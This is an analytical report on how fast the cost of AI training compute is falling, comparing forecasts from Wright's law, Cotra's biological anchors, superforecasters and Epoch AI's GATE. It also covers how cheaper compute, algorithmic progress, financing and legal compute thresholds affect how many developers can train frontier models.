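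If cumulative production grows at a steady logarithmic rate r, cost falls at the steady rate w × r, and Wright's law gives the same forecast as a time trend. For transistors, r was 0.58 and w × r was 0.49, almost the same as the 0.50 rate of cost decline that Lafond and colleagues measured directly. Across all the technologies, Wright's law forecast only slightly better than the time trend, even though they tested it using the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have.

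The two methods give different projections when the growth rate of production changes, as it probably will for AI chips. Spending multiplied by performance per dollar, both from Epoch AI's data, gives the computing performance sold, which grew 3.8-fold in 2024 and 3.1-fold in 2025. The data don't cover production before 2023, but Lafond and colleagues fill such gaps by assuming that earlier output grew at the same rate. On that assumption, cumulative output rose about twelvefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

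Performance per dollar rose 2.6-fold over the same two years, which implies a w of ln 2.6 / ln 12, or 0.38, the same as for solar modules. With the transistor's exponent, performance per dollar would have risen eightfold. The next table applies 0.38 to three paths for the next five years and shows how much buyers would have to spend on chips in the fifth year. They spent about $196 billion in 2025.

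| Yearly chip output | Growth in price-performance | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP after five years | Chip spending in year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the 2025 level | 12% a year | $42 million | $0.1 trillion |
| Doubles every year | 33% a year | $18 million | $1.3 trillion |
| Triples every year | 52% a year | $9 million | $5.2 trillion |

A time trend gives the same cost in all three rows. Under Wright's law, price-performance can keep growing at 49% a year only if output nearly triples every year. Buyers would have to spend $5 trillion a year on chips by then, which is unlikely. If Wright's law holds, the recent surge in production would explain the recent speed-up, and slower growth in production would end it.

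But the exponent is based on only two years of data, which include one change of chip generation. Lafond and colleagues also stress that nobody has established that production causes costs to fall. Lower prices increase sales, so the causation could run the other way, and research can make a product cheaper with little extra production. Nvidia must have designed Blackwell before most of the surge in output, which suggests that manufacturing experience was not the main reason for its better value. Wright's law is most useful here as a warning that the cost of compute could fall more slowly if spending on AI drops.

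### What AI forecasts assumed

The best-known forecast to depend on hardware prices is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, written in 2020 at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy profoundly, and when someone could afford that much. She assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, so price-performance would grow 32% a year. She called the price forecast, especially for the years after 2040, the least robust part of her work.

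In 2022 Cotra revised the starting price. Her reference chip was already two to three times worse than its successor, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental prices she had used, and utilisation had risen from a third to about a half. Together these corrections amount to a factor of 6 to 14, and she raised her estimate for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Five years of growth at 49% would have changed the estimate less, so checking the starting price may improve a forecast more than refining the yearly rate.

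Also in 2022, a forecasting tournament put similar questions to "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their median answers implied that a dollar would buy 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024 and that the cost of compute would halve every 4.1 years, so FLOP per dollar would grow 18% a year. Cotra was more optimistic about the short run because she counted gains specific to machine learning, such as lower precision, which the tournament's question left out. In the long run, the forecasts differed mostly because of disagreement over whether new technologies such as optical computing would make compute much cheaper.

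The superforecasters came closer on the starting price if the H100 is measured in BF16, and Cotra's revised estimate came closer if it is measured in FP8. At the 2025 ownership cost, an H100 delivered 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per dollar in BF16 and 2.1 × 10¹⁸ in FP8. Hadshar compared both forecasts with a 2023 Epoch AI estimate and found Cotra's closer.

Cotra's forecasts of yearly changes in hardware prices and spending have been fairly accurate so far, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve about 30% a year but which improved about 200% a year. She said she had spent the least time on that forecast, which she based mainly on one paper.

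In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) expected hardware to improve by at most about a factor of 100 in 15 years, because they saw no real successor to transistors and thought energy efficiency was approaching physical limits. That is at most about 36% a year, which is still faster than Cotra's rate. Their scepticism about AGI came mostly from multiplying the probabilities of ten separate steps, and from the amount of compute they thought human-level AI would need. If the recent 49% a year continued, hardware would improve by a factor of 100 in under 12 years.

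### The ceiling in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, caps hardware progress. Hardware performance starts at 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar of hardware, roughly what an H100 offers at $40,000, and can reach at most 10²³. Epoch AI derives the cap from the cost of energy. It takes a physical limit of about 5 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule and assumes that electricity falls to one cent per kilowatt-hour, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules, enough for roughly 10²⁴ operations. Spreading these over a ten-year life gives 10²³ a year.

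The default ceiling is 100,000 times the starting value. At a constant growth rate, the formula used earlier to convert a new chip's gain into years of progress gives the time to reach each ceiling:

| Ceiling, FLOP per year per dollar | Years at 49% a year | Years at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (lowest in the model's range) | 17 | 26 |
| 10²³ (default) | 29 | 44 |
| 10²⁵ (highest in the model's range) | 40 | 61 |

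The default overstates the room for improvement because it compares a 16-bit starting speed with a 4-bit limit. Epoch AI assumes that energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so the 16-bit limit would be 16 times lower. Hardware would reach it in about 22 years at 49% or 33 years at 30%. Epoch AI also acknowledges that bottlenecks other than energy may limit progress sooner.

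In *GATE*, hardware efficiency initially grows by 27.5% a year, compounded continuously, and the growth rate falls in proportion to the remaining distance to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude. If nothing else changed, hardware would take 29 years to get halfway there, compared with 21 without the slowdown. With the default settings, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only about 10%, while each doubling of hardware efficiency slows it by about 5%. Research spending therefore has to rise by nearly half for every doubling of efficiency to keep the pace steady.

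Over five years the ceiling hardly matters. Hardware improves about 3.7-fold with the slowdown and 4.0-fold without it. The other assumptions also give fairly similar results over this period:

| Forecast | Yearly growth in price-performance | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 18% | $32 million |
| Cotra | 32% | $19 million |
| *GATE* | 27.5%, then slowing | $20 million |
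| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | At most 36% | At least $16 million |

All four lie well within the random walk's range of $6 million to $68 million. The choice of rate matters much more over 30 years, when Cotra's rate would multiply the compute a dollar buys by about 4,100 and the superforecasters' rate would multiply it by 160.

### Five-year scenarios

Costs in these scenarios are in constant 2025 dollars. In the break scenario, ordinary chips improve by 30% a year and, three years from now, a new kind of chip goes on sale with five times their price-performance. The estimated probability of this scenario is 5%.

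| Scenario | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP after five years |
|---|---|
| Price-performance grows 30% a year | $20 million |
| Price-performance grows 49% a year | $10 million |
| Break: 30% a year and a fivefold gain | $4 million |
| Market price flat for two years, then 30% growth | $34 million |
| Market price flat throughout | $74 million |

The 5% is a judgement. Researchers have trained language models from scratch with analogue arithmetic, but only in small simulations, and the largest experiments that used light for training still relied mostly on GPUs. Three years is a short time to go from this research to a product that developers can buy by the thousand.

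A break with a low probability barely changes the average forecast. If there is a 5% chance of a break that lowers the cost from $20 million to $4 million, the expected cost is about $19 million. Raising the probability to 20% lowers the expected cost to about $17 million. The possibility of a break mainly makes very low costs more likely, so it matters most to someone planning for extreme outcomes.

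If the fivefold gain were over today's hardware instead, the new chip's lead would be only 2.3-fold by the time it went on sale. If both kinds of chip then improved at 30% a year, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $9 million after five years, rather than $4 million.

In the flat-price scenarios, chips improve but sellers keep the gains. Prices are unlikely to stay flat for five years, since Nvidia's margin would have to rise to about 95%, but two flat years are quite possible after the price rises of 2026. For a developer who rents, the projection starts from the rental price, which was $122 million for 10²⁶ FLOP in March 2026.

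The starting price also assumes BF16 training on H100s. A company training in FP8 on its own GB200s in mid-2026 paid about $24 million for the same number of operations, close to the 30% scenario's figure for an H100 owner after five years. Part of that saving was a one-off gain from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. The first two scenarios would reduce the $24 million to $6.5 million and $3.3 million after five years.

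### Continued trend, slowdown or break

The record suggests that the trend will continue. Farmer and Lafond used no information about how any technology worked, yet their forecasts had predictable errors. Trends did sometimes break, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting useless. Chip designers have also kept progress going before, by finding other ways to make processors faster after clock speeds stopped rising. Cotra argued similarly in 2020 that the older, faster trend in computing had lasted through several changes of hardware, so it would be odd to project the recent slowdown forward for much longer than the faster trend had lasted.

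The recent pace of gains may not last, because number formats have few bits left to cut and smaller transistors now add little. If half of a 30% annual growth rate came from shorter numbers and those gains ended, growth would fall to 14% a year and 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $38 million after five years. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that even a price halving every 2.5 years is too optimistic over 50 years. Prices have fallen faster than that since 2023, but three years of data are weak evidence about a 50-year trend. A slowdown is the more convincing forecast beyond about ten years, unless designers find another source of gains as large as shorter numbers.

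The cost of compute could start to fall faster because today's chips are still far from the physical limits of computing. Cotra listed optical computing, three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing as possible sources of later gains, along with technologies not yet imagined. Progress has also sped up sharply before. In Nordhaus's data, the yearly growth of computing per dollar more than tripled between the 1980s and the 1990s, so a forecaster in 1985 who relied on the recent trend would have been far too pessimistic. But none of these new kinds of chip has yet made training a large model cheaper, so there is no good evidence that a similar speedup will come within five years.

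### What should change the forecast

Prices alone are slow to settle the matter. The difference between 30% and 49% growth is 0.14 a year on a logarithmic scale, while a typical yearly shock is 0.22. Telling the two rates apart with reasonable confidence would take about ten years of prices, and longer if good years come in runs. Evidence about the causes of progress can arrive much sooner:

| Indicator | Continued trend | Slowdown | Break |
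|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP in FP8 on Rubin, against $2.4 million on the GB200 | $1.4 million or less | $1.8 million or more | – |
| Training in four bits or fewer | Large models train well and total cost falls | Extra training cancels the saving | – |
| Price-performance when growth in chip output slows | Keeps improving at the old rate | Slows too, as Wright's law predicts | – |
| Analogue or photonic training | Stays in simulations and small tests | Stays in simulations and small tests | Trains a model with billions of parameters for less than GPUs of the same date, counting the whole system |
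| Orders for new kinds of chip | Small trial systems | Small trial systems | A frontier developer buys thousands for training |

The Rubin thresholds assume two years between generations, with annual growth of 30% for the lower threshold and 14% for the higher. The comparison should use the same model and number format on both chips, and their hourly costs should assume the same working life. A single good result on Rubin would justify a small change in the forecast, because one generation can be unusually good or bad. A new kind of chip that trained a large model more cheaply would justify a much bigger change, because none has done so yet.

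## How cost changes the number of developers able to train frontier models

Cheaper compute lets more developers train a model of any given capability, but not necessarily a frontier model, because the leading developers get the lower price too and can spend the savings on a larger model. A forecaster might reasonably expect a hundred companies to be able to match GPT-4 in a few years, but only a handful to match the best model of that time.

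### Why leaders can stay ahead while capabilities spread

In a 2023 paper on the diffusion of AI capabilities, Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better hardware and algorithms. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance requires less investment, and the performance effect is that a given investment yields higher performance. Both effects apply to every developer who can use the improvements.

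Suppose three developers have fixed training budgets: a large company with $1 billion, a smaller one with $10 million and an individual with $10,000. A new capability costs $1 billion to train today, so only the large company can have it. If the cost of reaching that capability falls by a factor g each year, a developer whose budget is R times smaller has to wait

years = ln R / ln g.

If g is 8.9, a rate worked out below, the smaller company waits 2.1 years and the individual waits 5.3 years. After 5.3 years, $1 billion buys the equivalent of 100,000 times as much training as it does today, so the large company is still far ahead.

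Leaders' budgets also grow. If the large company's budget rises 3.5-fold a year and the smaller one's stays flat, the gap in spending grows from 100-fold to about 1,200-fold in two years. The smaller company then has to wait 3.2 years to match the leader's newest model.

A lead in compute can become less valuable, though. In the scaling example used earlier for 4-bit training, the part of the loss that training can remove halves with every 100-fold increase in compute. Suppose that part is 0.30 for the smaller company and 0.15 for the large one. After both increase their compute 100-fold, it falls to 0.15 and 0.075, which halves the gap between them. Some tasks also have a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. But in fields such as trading and law, where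 AI systems may compete directly, a small lead can be worth a lot. A company that leads early can also keep its customers by building its model into products they already use.

### Training a model of fixed capability

Algorithms have improved much faster than hardware. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a given performance takes a sixth of the operations a year later. If hardware price-performance also grows 49% a year, the cost of that performance falls by a factor of 6 × 1.49, or 8.9, each year. A 100-fold fall takes

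ln 100 / (ln 6 + ln 1.49) = 4.61 / (1.79 + 0.40) = 2.1 years.

A model that cost $74 million to train would then cost $740,000.

Hardware contributes only 18% of this progress on a logarithmic scale. The 100-fold fall would take 1.8 years if hardware's logarithmic rate of improvement doubled, so that price-performance grew 122% a year, and 2.6 years if hardware stopped improving.

Sixfold a year is high compared with earlier estimates. Pilz and colleagues cite research finding that the compute an image classifier needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, which is 2.5-fold progress a year. The 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, which is a 3.2-fold fall a year, including any savings from cheaper hardware. The table shows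 how many years a 100-fold fall would take at different rates.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Hardware stops improving | Hardware improves 49% a year | Hardware improves 122% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 5.0 years | 3.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 3.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.8 years |

The slower algorithms improve, the more a new kind of chip would matter.

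All these figures assume that every developer can use the latest methods. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say such methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a developer whose methods are one year out of date pays six times as much for the same performance. Hardware that improves by 49% a year would take four and a half years to make up the difference.

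### Algorithmic progress also needs compute

The calculation treats hardware and algorithms as independent, which they aren't. Researchers test their ideas by training models, so cheaper compute lets them test more ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

where labour includes the work of AI systems. With half the research compute and the same labour, software progress would be 0.73 times as fast.

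This makes hardware more important. Suppose algorithms improve sixfold a year as long as hardware keeps improving 49% a year. If hardware stops improving and nothing else changes, research compute falls further behind its old path every year, which slows software progress. The 100-fold fall in cost then takes 3.4 years, instead of the 2.6 it would take if software progress didn't slow. If hardware's logarithmic rate of improvement doubles, software progress speeds up, and the fall takes 1.6 years instead of 1.8. The exponents are uncertain, but any reasonable value would widen the range in the same way.

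METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI had caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli applied the formula to this estimate and found that AI's share fell below 50% after allowing for the extra compute that Anthropic would have had reason to buy.

Many algorithmic improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A rate of improvement measured on the largest models could therefore overstate how quickly small developers gain access to older capabilities.

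### Price and spending at the frontier

Frontier developers are competing with each other, so what matters is how much compute each can afford relative to the leader. If a developer has a budget B, the leader has a budget L and both pay a price p for each operation, their training runs differ in size by

(B / p) / (L / p) = B / L.

The price of compute does not affect how much of it a developer can buy relative to the leader. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget can train a model with a tenth of the leader's compute, whether 10²⁶ FLOP costs $74 million or $10 million.

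Leaders' budgets have been growing very quickly:

| What grew | Period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a frontier training run (Cottier and colleagues) | 2016–2023 | 2.4 times |
| Hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) | 2019–early 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Training cost of frontier language models (Epoch AI) | Since 2020 | 3.5 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute (You) | To 2026 | 3 times |
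| Anthropic's spending on compute (You) | 2023–2026 | 4 times |

For the first row, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The supercomputer figure, from Pilz and colleagues, measures the full purchase price of a machine. That price grew more slowly than the cost of training runs, which can also rise because developers use a machine for longer. The last two rows come from Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) and aren't limited to training. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

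If prices keep falling at the recent rate, a developer with a flat budget can buy 49% more compute each year. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the compute used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, so the gap between that developer and the frontier widens by a factor of 3.4 annually.

Whether cheaper chips would let more developers train frontier models depends on how the leading developers respond. If price-performance grew 122% a year instead of 49%, and leaders still wanted only five times as much compute each year, their training costs would grow 2.3-fold a year (5 / 2.22) instead of 3.4-fold, and more rivals could keep up. If leaders instead kept increasing their spending at the old rate, they would train larger models and the gap between them and their rivals would stay the same. The second response seems more likely, because leading developers have been buying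 about as much compute as their revenue and funding allow.

Slower growth in leaders' spending would do more to let other developers catch up. If a leader's spending grows 3.5-fold a year while another developer's doubles, the ratio of the leader's spending to the other's rises by a factor of 5.4 over three years. If the leader's spending grows only 1.7-fold a year, that ratio falls by a factor of 1.6 over the same period.

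Such a slowdown is plausible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the large cloud companies' capital spending grows about 70% a year. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than that as long as their share of the world's compute keeps rising. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if world spending on AI infrastructure more than doubled every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

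### How much compute frontier models use now

Training a frontier model may take less compute than outsiders had assumed. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress.

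Even at the March 2026 rental price for H100s, 10²⁶ FLOP cost $122 million, or about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter of 2026. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. That amount would have bought about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the March rental price, so most Claude models were far below the projected trend.

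The projection could still be right, because it concerns only the most expensive model and Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more compute. He considers 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP possible for one of them, though this is an outsider's guess.

If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a model near the frontier, hundreds of companies could afford the final run, but far fewer could afford the research that makes 10²⁶ FLOP enough. As calculated earlier, final runs took about 10% to 23% of research and development compute spending at the three companies for which Denain and Wu had data. Kaplan's statement is therefore much more encouraging for a newcomer that can copy Anthropic's methods than for one that has to discover them.

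### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and running models. It converts other chips into the number of H100s with the same computing capacity:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval | Relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
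| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 91% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 68% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 57% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 35% |

Together they had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide. The total is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how long after their sale chips are put to use. Much of the other 62% ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' language models, and models for images, biology or robotics.

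All five were within a factor of three of the leader, which is close enough for them to train models of similar size. The ranking by compute doesn't match the ranking by quality. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind was behind both OpenAI and Anthropic at coding with AI agents, although it probably had more compute than Anthropic.

Universities and governments are further behind. In their supercomputer study, Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year for companies and 1.9-fold for the public sector. Over six years, that difference widens the gap between them eightfold. Companies' share of total performance in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. However, the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and Chinese owners may be harder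 to track.

Chinese developers nevertheless train models close to the frontier and release many of them with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters. In May 2026, Epoch AI described open-weight models like DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". The falling cost of reaching a fixed capability may explain why. In late 2025, it cost about 7.3 times as much to get the same peak performance from H20s, the export version, as from Nvidia's best chips. If the cost of a given capability falls 8.9-fold a year, that price disadvantage amounts to a delay of about 11 months (ln 7.3 / ln 8.9 = 0.91 years). The actual delay could be shorter for developers who rent better chips abroad, or longer for those without the latest methods.

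American open-weight developers also train large models with modest amounts of compute. Training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra took 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of 10²⁶. Far more organisations can adapt a capable model than can train one from scratch, because developers who start from an open-weight model don't have to pay for its original training.

### A sudden gain for everyone or for one developer

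If a new chip suddenly gave five times the operations per dollar and anyone could buy it, every developer could train a model with five times the compute on the same budget. A given budget would be enough to train a model of fixed capability about nine months sooner (ln 5 / ln 8.9 = 0.73 years). The ratio between developers' budgets would stay the same, so the number of developers near the frontier would not necessarily change.

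If only one developer had the chip, it could instead gain a large lead in compute over the others. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, from one unit to four. If the three new units had cost a fifth as much, the same money would have bought 15, for a total of 16, four times what OpenAI actually had. The other four developers in the table would then have had 9% to 23% of OpenAI's compute instead of 35% to 91%. The advantage could also grow over time, because by the formula Tadepalli uses, four times the research compute with the same labour would make software progress almost twice as fast.

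Google already has a version of this advantage, because it doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on its own TPUs. Yet Google DeepMind had no clear lead in compute at the end of 2025, since Google used about half of its machine-learning compute for its cloud business and part of the rest for products such as recommendation systems. Google also supplies TPUs to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Selling compute can be more profitable than using it in-house, so a company with a much better chip wouldn't necessarily keep the chip to itself.

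A government might be more willing to restrict access. If American developers could buy a chip with five times the price-performance and Chinese developers couldn't, the Chinese developers' delay would grow by about nine months at current rates. If only Chinese developers had the chip, and it had five times the price-performance of Nvidia's best hardware, they would go from paying 7.3 times as much as American developers for the same compute to paying a fifth as much.

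### Capital, chips, staff and data

Even when each computing operation is cheap, a new developer needs a lot of money upfront. Buying the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about 20 times the value of the hardware used up in the final training run. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid most of this upfront expense by renting, but someone still has to finance the equipment.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for TPU systems that Anthropic will lease for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom will cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt. Another $15.2 billion is funding five data centres, and Google is providing similar support.

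Most of the debt that Broadcom supports carries an interest rate of 5.75%, while the debt it doesn't support carries 8.5%. On $24 billion, the difference would be $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this figure as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because lenders at the lower rate also get repaid first. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading developers. A start-up with neither Anthropic's revenue growth nor a supplier willing to back its debts can't expect the same terms.

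When chips are scarce, having the money to train a frontier model may not be enough. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Small developers that need a cluster for one training run have to compete with deals of that size.

Staff costs don't fall with the price of chips. According to Epoch AI figures reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute for research, training and running models. Halving the price of compute would have cut its total spending by 35%, and even with free compute it would have spent $2.9 billion. If staff account for 40% of a model's development cost, near the middle of the range Cottier and colleagues found, a 100-fold fall in the other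 costs would make the model only about 2.5 times cheaper to develop. A developer copying an older model needs fewer researchers, so staff costs matter most at the frontier.

Data can also favour large developers. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2022 forecast that high-quality language data could run out by 2026, but note that better algorithms also reduce the data a model needs. Developers have since made more use of text generated by other models, which lets them use compute to produce some of their data. Cheaper chips lower the cost of generating that text, but do little for a newcomer who lacks private data or a stronger model to learn from.

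### Counting models above a legal threshold

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. As compute gets cheaper and budgets grow, more models exceed any fixed threshold.

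Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They projected the total compute used for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. These are their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year:

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
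|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |

They also expect about 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, with no upward trend. The difference between the two forecasts follows from the pattern of model sizes. Historically, models ten times as large have received about ten times as much compute in total, so each tenfold range of sizes contains roughly the same number of models. That number is approximately

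ln 10 / s,

where s is the largest run's share of all training compute in that year. With s at 16%, the middle of Kumar and Manning's assumed range, the result is 15 models. The price of compute doesn't appear in the formula. What matters is how concentrated training is.

The range between a fixed compute threshold and the largest model widens every year. If the largest training run grows fourfold in a year, the range widens by 0.6 orders of magnitude and includes about nine more new models than the year before. This is close to Kumar and Manning's forecast that the yearly number of new models above 10²⁵ FLOP will rise from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

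By the same reasoning, if hardware price-performance grew 122% a year instead of 49% and spending stayed the same, the largest training run after three years would be 3.3 times as large as it would be at the slower rate. About eight more models a year would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, but the number within a factor of ten of the largest would stay at 15.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and got similar results. It projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's median of 24 by the end of 2026. By 2030 it projected 235, with 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. It also projected a median of 11 notable models a year by 2030 that use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, but the same scenarios range from 3 to 56, so the number of developers near the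 frontier is very uncertain.

Both forecasts mostly cover models that meet Epoch AI's notability criteria, so their counts tend to be too low. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the count for 10²⁶ FLOP could be too high, because developers may choose to get better performance from the same compute instead of training larger models. Both forecasts count models rather than developers, and one company can release several models a year.

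Better algorithms also change which capabilities a compute threshold covers. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a capability that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 10²⁵ about 15 months later. A regulator would have to lower the threshold tenfold every 15 months to keep covering models with that capability, but raise it about fourfold a year to keep the number of regulated models steady, so no single threshold can do both.

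Training compute has also become a weaker guide to capability. Epoch AI, writing with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model trained to reason at length. It estimated that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's initial training. Scores on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 computed for longer before answering. A small model can also learn from a larger one, while the rules may count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute.

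Anthropic has changed the compute threshold it recommends. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If price-performance keeps growing at 30% to 49% a year, 10²⁵ FLOP will cost only $1 million to $2 million by about 2030. A threshold based on compute alone would then cover many small companies and university laboratories, which limiting the rule to large developers would avoid.
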